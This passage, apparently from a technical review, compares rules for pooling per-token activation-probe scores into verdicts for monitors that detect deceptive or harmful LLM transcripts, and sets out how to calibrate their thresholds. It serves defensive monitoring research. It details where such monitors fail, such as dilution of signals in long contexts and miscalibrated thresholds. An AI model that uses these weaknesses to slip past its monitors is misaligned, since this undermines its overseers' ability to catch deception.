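For π = 1% and d = 2.33, a token with a score of 0 contributes −0.01, one with a score of 2 contributes 0.06, and one with a score of 4 contributes 2.1. Doubling the score from 2 to 4 therefore multiplies the contribution by more than 30. The best rule gives almost no weight to ordinary scores and adds up the few very high ones. If exactly one token is positive and we don't know which, the likelihood ratio is the average of e^(d·z − d²/2) over all tokens. As d grows, the highest score increasingly dominates this average, and the best rule gets closer to taking the maximum.

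### How the maximum's threshold rises with length

Let α be the chance that one ordinary token scores above the threshold. A harmless transcript avoids a flag only if all n of its tokens stay below, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n when they are independent. Therefore

FPR = 1 − (1 − α)^n.

This formula gives the 15% for a detector that flags 1% of turns at random in a 16-turn trajectory, since 1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 0.15. The same problem comes up whenever one positive test out of several is enough for a positive verdict. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks in AI-written text, considers a verifier who doesn't know which tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) was used to produce a text, and so tests it under every candidate. If each test uses the threshold meant for a single test, the overall FPR can rise above its intended level, so the verifier has to calibrate the combined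 decision.

For a transcript FPR of 1%, α has to be about 0.01/n. For 500 tokens that is 0.002%, which requires a threshold of 4.11.

| Tokens in transcript | Threshold for 1% FPR | Chance that a positive token passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 50% |
| 50 | 3.54 | 11% |
| 500 | 4.11 | 3.8% |
| 5,000 | 4.61 | 1.1% |
| 50,000 | 5.07 | 0.3% |

The threshold rises slowly, but each step makes it much harder for a positive token to pass. What helps the maximum is that a deceptive transcript needs only one token above the threshold. If β is the chance that a positive token passes, then

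TPR = 1 − (1 − α)^(n−k) · (1 − β)^k.

With 50 positive tokens out of 500, each with a 3.8% chance, the TPR is 86%. The two rules compare as follows at 1% FPR:

| Positive tokens | All tokens | TPR, mean | TPR, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 99.8% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 25% | 44% |

Moving the same 50 positive tokens into a transcript ten times as long cuts the maximum's TPR by about half and the mean's by three quarters. Kramár and colleagues based a probe for Gemini on a maximum because taking the maximum resists dilution in long contexts.

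The figures for the maximum hold only if the threshold is set for the transcript's length. If someone sets it at 4.11 for 500-token transcripts and then applies it to 5,000-token ones, the FPR rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. At 50,000 tokens it reaches 63%. With an unadjusted threshold, the mean misses deceptive transcripts, while the maximum flags harmless ones. A monitor for transcripts of mixed length therefore needs thresholds that vary with length.

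### What correlation and outliers do to the maximum

Correlation between token scores lowers the FPR of the maximum, because high scores tend to occur together in the same transcripts. For normal scores with positive correlations, Slepian's inequality implies that the FPR is at most the value given by the formula for independent tokens. If all the tokens in a transcript had the same score, the FPR would be α.

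As an intermediate case, suppose 500 tokens come in 50 runs of ten, and all ten tokens in a run have the same score. The threshold of 4.11 then gives an FPR of only 0.1%, so the evaluator can lower it to 3.54, the value for 50 independent tokens. But the 50 positive tokens now form only five runs, which give the probe five independent chances to exceed the threshold instead of 50. Even with the lower threshold, the TPR of the maximum falls from 86% to 46%. The TPR of the mean falls further, from 99.8% to 25%, so the maximum is now the better rule for the same number of positive tokens.

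The rules differ even more when scores are weakly correlated across the whole transcript. The correlation of 0.01 that reduced the mean's TPR to 42% leaves the maximum's at about 84%. A small offset shared by all the scores is large compared with the noise in an average of 500 scores, but tiny compared with the maximum's threshold of 4.11. The effective sample size from the formula above therefore applies only to the mean.

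Outliers are a greater problem for the maximum. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary tokens scores 6, perhaps because it is an alarming word in a harmless sentence. About 5% of harmless 500-token transcripts then contain such a token, so an evaluator who wants an FPR of at most 1% has to set the threshold above 6. At that threshold, 50 positive tokens together have less than a 1% chance of triggering a flag. The same outlier raises the mean of 500 tokens by 0.012, about a quarter of the mean's standard deviation, and the mean still catches more than 99% of transcripts with 50 positive tokens.

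A single word can change a probe's verdict. In one test by McKenzie and colleagues, a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Their probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". That probe used a weighted average, and a pure maximum would depend even more on a single word.

### Two meanings of max pooling

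Papers often call these rules mean pooling and max pooling, but "max pooling" can refer to two different calculations. One takes the highest token score, as above. The other takes the highest value of each entry of the activation vectors across all tokens, combines these values into one new vector, and scores that vector.

Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the maximum of each entry across the two tokens instead gives the vector (1, 1), which has a score of 0. With weights of (1, 1), the maximum token score is still 1, but the vector (1, 1) has a score of 2.

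For a linear probe, the mean doesn't have this ambiguity. Bajwa and Poesio score every token and then average the scores, but they would get the same number if they averaged the activations first and scored the result.

Fujikawa and Sato use the entry-by-entry version, after a small network has transformed the activations. This version can combine evidence from different parts of an answer, which the highest token score can't do. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also uses it to classify text on environmental, social and governance topics. The entry-by-entry version worked best for the social and governance tasks, while the last token alone worked best for the environmental one. Good results for this version are only indirect evidence about taking the highest token score.

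### Where the two ROC curves cross

With 30 positive tokens out of 500, neither rule is better at every threshold:

| Transcript FPR | TPR, mean | TPR, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 29% |
| 1% | 79% | 69% |
| 5% | 93% | 93% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 99.6% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, taking the mean catches nearly twice as many deceptive transcripts as taking the maximum. Comparing AUCs would not reveal this difference, because both rules have an AUC of about 0.99. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 5%.

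The curves cross because a stricter threshold reduces detection more for the maximum than for the mean. Lowering the FPR from 5% to 0.1% raises the maximum's threshold from 3.71 to 4.61. The chance that a given positive token passes falls from 8.3% to 1.1%, so the expected number that pass falls from 2.5 to 0.3. The mean's threshold rises from 1.64 to 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average, but the deceptive transcripts centre on 3.13, so about half still pass.

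At a fixed FPR of 1%, the mean and the maximum tie when about 25 of 500 tokens (5%) are positive, or about 78 of 5,000 (1.6%). They also nearly tie on the previous section's 400-token reply with 20 lying tokens. If scores are independent and d = 2.33, the mean would catch 50% of such replies and the maximum 58%.

The break-even points depend on the assumptions. In the example with runs of ten, the maximum outperforms the mean even when 10% of the tokens are positive, but the mean would do better if outliers were frequent. The evaluator should therefore compare the two rules on real transcripts, at the FPR the monitor will use.

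### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80.

| Rule | Score for the conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores |
| Maximum | Highest token score |
| Last token | Score of the final token |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 tokens in a row |
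| Softmax | Weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens get more weight |
| Attention | Weighted average with weights that the probe learns separately |

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on texts of about 20 to 200 words that GPT-4o had written to be high-stakes or low-stakes. They tested them on quite different material, including medical transcripts, conversations with tool calls, and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these texts as well. They dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced each dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes. For each rule, they trained a separate probe three times. The comparison therefore covers both how the rules combine scores and how well probes learn under them, whereas the worked example above keeps the probe fixed.

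Attention, softmax and the mean, the three rules that use every token, did best and differed only slightly. The last-token rule did poorly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" has a high score, but the words "research" and "purposes" make the verdict low-stakes. Taking the maximum would keep only the score for "jammer".

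The maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the better methods on one dataset, MTS Dialog, a set of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues think specific words may determine the label there. The dataset is small, with 274 conversations for development and 86 for testing, so the result only weakly supports that explanation.

With little training data, the mean outperformed the other two leading rules, attention and softmax, which needed more examples to reach their best performance.

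The six rules are ranked by AUC. Since ROC curves can cross, the order might differ at 1% FPR, where even the best probe had a TPR of only 43% despite its high AUC. The TPR at 1% FPR was low on every dataset except MT Samples, a collection of medical transcriptions.

### A rounding error that made averaging look useless

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict whether a reasoning model will give a harmful answer. The probes read activations from the prompt and from the reasoning the model writes before answering. In the first submitted version, average pooling seemed to fail completely. It scored near chance, which suggested that long stretches of ordinary reasoning had diluted the signal.

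The revised version traces the failure to rounding. The probe for average pooling computes a number in the thousands for each class, and its verdict depends on the difference between these numbers, which is typically around 1. The original evaluation stored them in bfloat16, a compact format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048, bfloat16 can represent only every eighth whole number, so class values of 2,003 and 2,001 would both become 2,000 and their difference would be lost.

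With a more precise format, average pooling reached a mean AUC of 0.913 across seven models and four kinds of training data, compared with 0.925 for max pooling and 0.720 for the last token. Max pooling did better than average pooling in 18 of the 28 combinations, and the last token did worse than both in all 28.

The gap is small on average but large in some cases, and either method can have the higher AUC. For Gemma-4-12B with one kind of training data, average pooling had an AUC of 0.953 and max pooling 0.862. For Qwen3-14B with another kind, average pooling had an AUC of 0.814 and max pooling 0.948.

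The two probes also differ in more than their pooling rule. The max-pooling probe is a small neural network that takes the highest value of each transformed entry, while the average-pooling probe is a simpler statistical classifier, so part of any gap could come from the classifiers. The results do show that both pooled probes work on long reasoning texts, and they no longer support the idea that averaging destroys the signal.

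The results also suggest why a single token is a poor basis for a verdict. The last-token probe's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the verdict could depend on exactly where the reasoning stopped. The running average is steadier, but each new token moves it less as the text gets longer, so it responds slowly to a late change.

### Fitting at the last token and scoring everywhere

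Taking the maximum can also work badly because the probe was trained on different tokens from the ones it scores. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear directions for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, using the activations at the last token of each text in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They then scored new texts using either the last token alone or the highest score that the same direction gave to any token.

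| Property | Model | AUC, last token | Change with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 |

The maximum was worse in all six cases, and each loss was statistically significant. For truthfulness in Gemma, the AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.868. Under the normal model, that would reduce the TPR at 1% FPR from 62% to 23%.

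Sadeghi and Becker explain that activations in the middle of a text differ in mean and spread from those at its end. A direction that separates true from false answers at the last token may pick up something unrelated at the tenth. Taking the maximum then selects the highest-scoring token, even if its score has little to do with truth.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested mean pooling, which performed about as well as the last token. It was worse by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and better by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, although the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant. But for this test they fitted a new direction to the averaged activations, so they fitted and scored it on the same kind of input. The results therefore don't show that the mean is a better rule than the maximum. A fair comparison would also fit a direction for the maximum on tokens from all positions, and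 they did not run that test.

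## Top-k, rolling windows and learned weights

The mean uses every token and the maximum uses only one, but a lie usually spans several tokens, often in a row. Several rules fall between these extremes, differing in how many tokens they count, whether those tokens must be adjacent, and whether the weights are fixed or learned.

### Averaging the highest scores or the highest stretch

Write z_t for the score at token t of a transcript with n tokens. Top-k averages the k highest scores, wherever they occur:

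S = (z₍₁₎ + z₍₂₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎) / k

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest score, z₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. Setting k = 1 gives the maximum, and k = n gives the mean. The rule suits cases where about k tokens carry the evidence, even if those tokens are far apart.

The maximum of rolling means averages every stretch of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

S = max over t of (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−w+1)) / w

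A rolling window of one token gives the maximum score, and a window of all n tokens gives the mean. This rule suits evidence concentrated in one passage about as long as the window.

An exponential moving average updates a single number at each token, and the transcript's score is the highest value it reaches:

E_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · E_(t−1), with E₀ = 0, and S = max over t of E_t

Kramár and colleagues credit this rule to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. It also suits evidence in one passage, and is convenient for live monitoring because the monitor doesn't have to store earlier scores. With α = 1 it is the maximum, and with a smaller α earlier tokens count for longer. If the scores are independent, the moving average is eventually as noisy as a plain mean of (2 − α)/α tokens, which is 3 tokens for α = 0.5 and 19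 for α = 0.1. It never becomes a plain mean, because recent tokens always weigh more.

Three eight-token texts show the differences. The first has a single spike (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second has a run of moderate scores (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the third has the same scores scattered (2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0).

| Rule | Spike | Run | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
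| Top-k, k = 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5, then maximum | 3 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Maximum | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Choosing the right window width can matter more than choosing between the mean and the maximum. Suppose the idealised probe from the previous section, with d = 2.33 and independent scores, reads a transcript in which 10 of 500 tokens are deceptive. To keep the arithmetic simple, we split the transcript into separate blocks instead of using a sliding window, and take the highest block mean. Blocks of 10 tokens give 50 block means, so the threshold for a 1% FPR is 3.54 standard deviations of a block mean. The mean of a block full of deceptive tokens is on average 2.33 × √10, or 7.4, standard deviations above that of an ordinary block, so it almost always exceeds the threshold.

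| Block length | TPR at 1% FPR, deceptive tokens fill one block | TPR at 1% FPR, deceptive tokens in ten different blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum) | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 50 | 58% | 3% |
| 500 (mean) | 10% | 10% |

In the row for single tokens, every deceptive token is its own block, so the two arrangements are the same. With blocks of 10, the TPR depends almost entirely on whether the deceptive tokens are together. Top-k ignores position, and with k = 10 it would catch a little over half of the transcripts in either arrangement.

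### Concept signals in the upper tail

The number of tokens a rule should count depends on how many show the behaviour clearly. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* for concepts such as joy in texts and people in images. They scored each token (for images, a patch of the picture) by how well its activation matched a direction for the concept, much as a linear probe does. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of unrelated tokens. Yet most images containing the concept had at least one token that scored this high.

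This pattern favours the maximum. On three text datasets, Goldberg and colleagues found that the maximum reached F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for the mean. F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flags that are correct. They also found that detection usually worked best when the threshold let through only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens. A lower threshold let in more genuine tokens but also more noise. The threshold made little difference for concepts found by sparse autoencoders, which already push most activations to zero.

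The 5% to 10% is a share of the concept's tokens pooled over all examples, so it doesn't mean that k should be 5% to 10% of a transcript's tokens. If deception followed the same pattern, a lie of 20 tokens might contain only one or two with a clear signal, which would favour a small k.

Goldberg and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If a head responds to a concept and also strengthens it, each pass multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by a factor above 1. When a few scores are unusually high, the gaps among the high scores grow fastest. In their model, this growth eventually stops because attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the high scores become similar again.

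The result seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the maximum did worse than the last token. The results may differ because the concepts in the SuperActivator study belong to particular words or parts of an image, whereas the truth of an answer often depends on the whole statement.

### Softmax and attention weights

Softmax weighting uses every token but gives higher-scoring tokens more weight:

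S = Σ w_t · z_t, with w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. For the text with a single spike of 6, a temperature of 0.1 gives a score of 6.00, the same as the maximum. A temperature of 1 gives 5.90, and a temperature of 10 gives 1.24, not far above the mean of 0.75. The rule works well when an unknown number of tokens carry strong evidence, because it doesn't require choosing k or w in advance.

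Softmax weighting can still dilute a signal, because the weights always add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, a token with a score of 6 among 499 tokens with a score of 0 gets 45% of the weight, and the transcript scores 2.7. If 900,000 other tokens have a score of 0, the same token gets 0.04% of the weight, and the transcript scores 0.003. At temperature τ, a single token among n tokens with a score of 0 needs a score of about τ · ln(n) to get half of the weight. At a temperature of 1, that is 6.2 for 500 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000.

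An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has one vector q for how much a token should count and another vector v for what the token indicates:

S = Σ a_t · (v · h_t), with a_t = e^(q · h_t) / Σ_s e^(q · h_s)

Learned weights let a token with a low score have a large weight. In the jammer conversation from McKenzie and colleagues, "research" could lower the verdict a lot, but softmax weighting would give it little weight because its score is low. The rule therefore suits evidence whose meaning depends on a few informative words, including reassuring ones. Computing it live takes little computation because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the monitor keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator and adds one term to each at every token.

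Like "max pooling", "softmax" can refer to two calculations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the softmax weights come from the activations themselves, and the probe then scores the combined vector.

Probes often have several attention heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs. In EleutherAI's *attention probes*, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, but those with one head had mixed results. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) also affected how well mean probes did.

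### Adding up several maxima

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

S = Σ_h max over t of (v_h · y_t)

Here y_t is the activation after it has passed through a small neural network, and each head h has its own vector v_h. The heads can pick different tokens, so MultiMax suits tasks with several distinct clues that may occur far apart. For example, one head might respond to a security flaw and another to a sign, thousands of tokens later, that the user wants to exploit it. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline and describes it as a probe designed to prevent dilution in long contexts.

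Fujikawa and Sato use an entry-by-entry maximum, which works in a similar way because each entry can come from a different token. They tested it on long answers from three models, under two length limits. They report that it had the highest mean AUC in all six combinations of model and limit, and beat probes that read one fixed position by 6.8 to 21.8 points. But the longest answers averaged under 1,000 tokens.

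Summing each head's maximum score can cause false alarms on texts much longer than those used to set the threshold. If a head's scores on benign text are independent and standard normal, its highest score averages about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and 4.9 over a million. With ten heads, the sum therefore rises by about 16. If the heads are also independent, the standard deviation of the sum over 1,000 tokens is about 1.1. The rise is proportional to the number of heads, while the standard deviation is proportional to its square root, so a threshold set on short texts becomes less suitable for long ones as heads are added.

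### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested most of these rules on prompts far longer than those in the training data. They trained their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash activations from 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The tests included 812 benign coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and long prompts that contained an attack.

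For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the threshold on validation data, using a formula that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the long tests show how a probe and threshold chosen on short text perform on long prompts.

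| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
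| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% |

The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, as dilution would predict. The attention probe had the same problem. Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long prompts as too many false alarms, but in these results it raised no false alarms and missed 87.9% of the attacks. An attack's share of the attention weights may have become too small.

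The moving-average probe made the opposite error. With α = 0.5, it averages over only about three tokens, so it behaves much like a plain maximum. If a long prompt gave it m times as many independent chances of a false alarm as a short one, its FPR on long prompts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0101)^m. An FPR of 13.6% corresponds to m ≈ 14, which is probably far less than the increase in length. Correlation between scores may explain part of the difference, though the long prompts could also differ from the short ones in content.

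This probe was also trained under one rule and scored under another. Kramár and colleagues fitted its weights with the mean and added the moving average and maximum only at test time. Sadeghi and Becker similarly fitted directions to averaged activations and scored with the maximum, but this never beat using the last token.

The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82.1% of benign long prompts, compared with 7.8% for the 10-head version. Adding the maxima from more heads could produce this gap, but MultiMax results varied widely between training runs, so the number of heads may not explain all of it.

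The selected probe combines attention with rolling windows. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average:

S = max over t of [Σ a_j · (v · y_j) / Σ a_j], with both sums over the last 10 tokens

The weights add up to 1 within each window, so the other 900,000 tokens can't dilute a passage that contains an attack. Training with windows may matter as much as scoring with them. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe with rolling windows and another with ordinary attention, then scored both with MultiMax. The probe trained with rolling windows flagged 1.8% of benign long prompts and missed 1.7% of long attacks. The one trained with ordinary attention flagged 44.0% of benign long prompts.

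### Why no rule won everywhere

The moving-average probe missed 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.3% for the selected probe. But it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11.5% for the selected probe. Each probe has a single threshold, so the results show one point on its ROC curve for each kind of prompt. A low miss rate can therefore mean that the probe separates attacks from harmless conversations well or that it flags almost everything.

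The kinds of prompts also differ in where the evidence is. A long prompt can contain one harmful request in a large amount of harmless code, which suits a narrow window. In a multi-turn attack, the intent may become clear only over several turns, which a 10-token window can't cover. Kramár and colleagues themselves point to the variety of their tests and the similarity between attacks and legitimate security work.

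The best probes were too close to rank. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, designed a probe resembling MultiMax. That probe flagged 1.7% of benign long prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks, and its overall weighted error was 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of comparisons. The rolling-window probe scored with MultiMax had an even lower error of 2.50%, but they didn't select it because its error bars were much larger.

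After training on long prompts, the ordinary attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%. But this training took 22 times the resources. If a model's activations have 4,096 entries stored at two bytes each, the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes per layer. The full set of long prompts didn't fit into the accelerators' memory, so the training code had to keep moving data in and out.

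When training and test texts are similar, simpler rules may be enough. On 12 public datasets, using Gemma-2-9B activations, the ordinary attention probe and AlphaEvolve's probes both had a median AUC of about 0.975, compared with 0.969 for attention probes scored with MultiMax.

### Training on labels for whole exchanges

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has to score an exchange while the model is still writing, but its training labels describe the finished exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text even though only one later turns harmful. If every token is given its exchange's label, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared text.

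Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They replaced each token score with the average over the last 16 tokens, written z̄_t, so that one spike counts for less. They also weighted the training loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is:

Loss = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and τ is 1. The weights have the same form as in softmax weighting, but they apply to the loss at each position, so the probe still produces a separate prediction at every token.

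For example, in a harmful exchange with 100 windows that score −4 and 10 that score 3, the 100 low-scoring windows get only 0.9% of the total weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring them as harmless. In a harmless exchange with 109 windows at −4 and one at 3, the single false alarm gets 91% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues want this asymmetry because a single flag can block the rest of a reply.

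In tests, each change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window.

### Training on the eight highest windows

Softmax weighting can concentrate training on one alarming passage, even if the rest of the exchange shows that it is harmless. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They kept the 16-token windows but averaged the eight highest window scores and compared that average with the exchange's label.

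They also added a penalty for uneven scores in benign exchanges:

V = Σ p_t · (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

The weight p_t is larger for windows with higher scores, and μ is the weighted mean of the window scores. The penalty, multiplied by 0.01, discourages isolated peaks. It doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, where evidence can appear in separate places.

As the formula is written, the windows overlap, so the eight highest windows can all owe their scores to the same token. A single token with a score of 16 raises 16 different windows by 1 each. If all other scores are zero, the average of the eight highest windows is 1, the same as the single highest window. Even eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens. The protection against one-token spikes therefore comes mainly from averaging over 16 tokens, though spreading the training over eight windows may still produce a better probe.

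He and colleagues report a 35.55% gain in TPR at 1% FPR over strong baselines, starting from an AUC of 0.974. They call the gain "relative", but it is probably in percentage points. The 16.80% gain they report alongside it is clearly in points, since it is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. If the TPR gain is also in points, the baseline caught at most 64% of harmful exchanges.

The AUC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. Under the normal model, that would raise the TPR at 1% FPR from 66% to 74%, a gain of 8 percentage points, or 12% relative. The reported gain is much larger, whether it is absolute or relative, so most of the improvement was at low FPRs, which barely affect the AUC.

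To measure that part, He and colleagues also use a log-space AUC. It covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic axis, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two changes had these effects:

| Training method | Log-space AUC, biology | Log-space AUC, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 16-token windows, softmax-weighted loss | 65.4% | 78.9% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% | 81.0% |
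| Eight highest windows, penalty on benign exchanges | 82.2% | 81.7% |

In biology, most of the gain came from using the eight highest windows. In chemistry, the gains were about as large as the variation between training runs. Using four or sixteen windows gave worse results than using eight. The deployed score is a moving average, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, here with α = 0.1. Larger values of α made detection steadily worse, so averaging over a longer span helped in these tests.

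The biology figures average two test sets, and the rules differed most on one of them, a collection of conversations that included both harmful and legitimate biology. The new method reached a log-space AUC of 68.3% on that set, while a rolling-window attention probe modelled on the one selected for Gemini reached 19.6%. The same rolling-window probe scored 93.4% on the other biology set, so a rule that works well on one kind of benign text can fail on benign text that shares its vocabulary with the attacks.

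The new method didn't remove that problem. He and colleagues tested 448 harmless prompts containing alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on them. The new method still beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.5 AUC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. Most probes also wrongly flagged questions about winning a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

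The new method lost much of its advantage on the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges. On medical transcriptions, with Llama, it reached a log-space AUC of 79.9%, below the plain mean (88.5%) and attention (90.3%). On conversations with tool calls it did best, with 55.6% against 50.7% for the mean. He and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the shorter texts and to a looser definition of what counts as high-stakes.

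## Setting the threshold for a response or an episode

Each of these rules reduces a transcript to one score, but an evaluator still has to choose the threshold at which that score raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on the unit being scored, the aggregation rule, and the length and kind of text. To set it, the evaluator therefore needs whole transcripts, scored exactly as the monitor will score them.

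### Calibrating on whole transcripts

1. Choose the unit on which a false alarm costs something, such as a response that gets blocked or an episode that goes to a reviewer.
2. Choose an alarm budget, the largest share of benign units that the monitor may flag.
3. Collect benign examples of that unit and score them with the final aggregation rule.
4. Sort the scores and place the threshold at the quantile that meets the budget.
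5. Count the alarms on fresh benign examples of the same length and kind.

With 1,000 benign episodes and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new benign episode is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it scores above the threshold with probability 10/1,001.

Many monitors raise an alarm as soon as a running score crosses the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step. For such a monitor, the transcript's score in step 3 is the most alarming value the running score reaches, even if the running score later falls back.

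A threshold tuned on tokens can't replace this procedure. In the idealised example from earlier sections, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary tokens. The same threshold would flag 99% of benign transcripts if applied to the maximum score over 500 independent tokens, and almost none if applied to their mean score.

Converting a false positive rate per turn or per attempt into a rate for the whole episode or case doesn't work either, because false alarms may cluster. Gao gives a range of 5% to 50% per case for ten attempts with a 5% false positive rate each, and 40% if the false alarms are independent.

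Changing the aggregation rule also requires a new threshold. For the same 500-token transcripts and the same 1% budget, the mean needed a threshold of 0.104 and the maximum needed 4.11. Keeping 0.104 after switching from the mean to the maximum would flag almost every transcript. Smaller changes, such as a wider rolling window or more attempts per case, also matter. When Gao recalibrated a detector that combines a probe with text features, the detector caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold with one attempt per case, and 1 of 38 with ten.

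### How many benign transcripts are enough

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarm on m fresh, independent benign transcripts. If its true FPR were α, this would happen with probability (1 − α)^m. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below α, this probability must be at most 5%, so

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

For an FPR of 1%, m is 299. A single false alarm raises the requirement by more than half:

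| FPR to rule out | Transcripts needed, no false alarm | Transcripts needed, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The same minimum applies to setting a threshold. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest of 299 benign scores, they can be 95% confident that the FPR on new transcripts from the same source is below 1%.

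Schirmer and colleagues distinguish this guarantee from a weaker one, under which the FPR meets the budget only on average over possible calibration sets. For a 1% budget, the weaker guarantee needs only 99 benign transcripts. But an evaluator has just one calibration set, and the FPR it produces may exceed the budget. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) simulated how much the FPR varies between calibration sets for detectors of AI-written text. With 100 calibration texts, the average FPR was 0.93%, but the central 95% of results ranged from 0.02% to 3.71%. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to 0.52% to 1.78%.

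The stronger guarantee costs detections when benign data are scarce. Gao places the threshold at the lowest benign score for which the 95% upper bound on the FPR stays within the budget. If that is the r-th highest of m scores, the expected FPR is r/(m + 1). For a 5% budget, this gives:

| Benign units | Threshold | Expected FPR | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | None possible | – | – |
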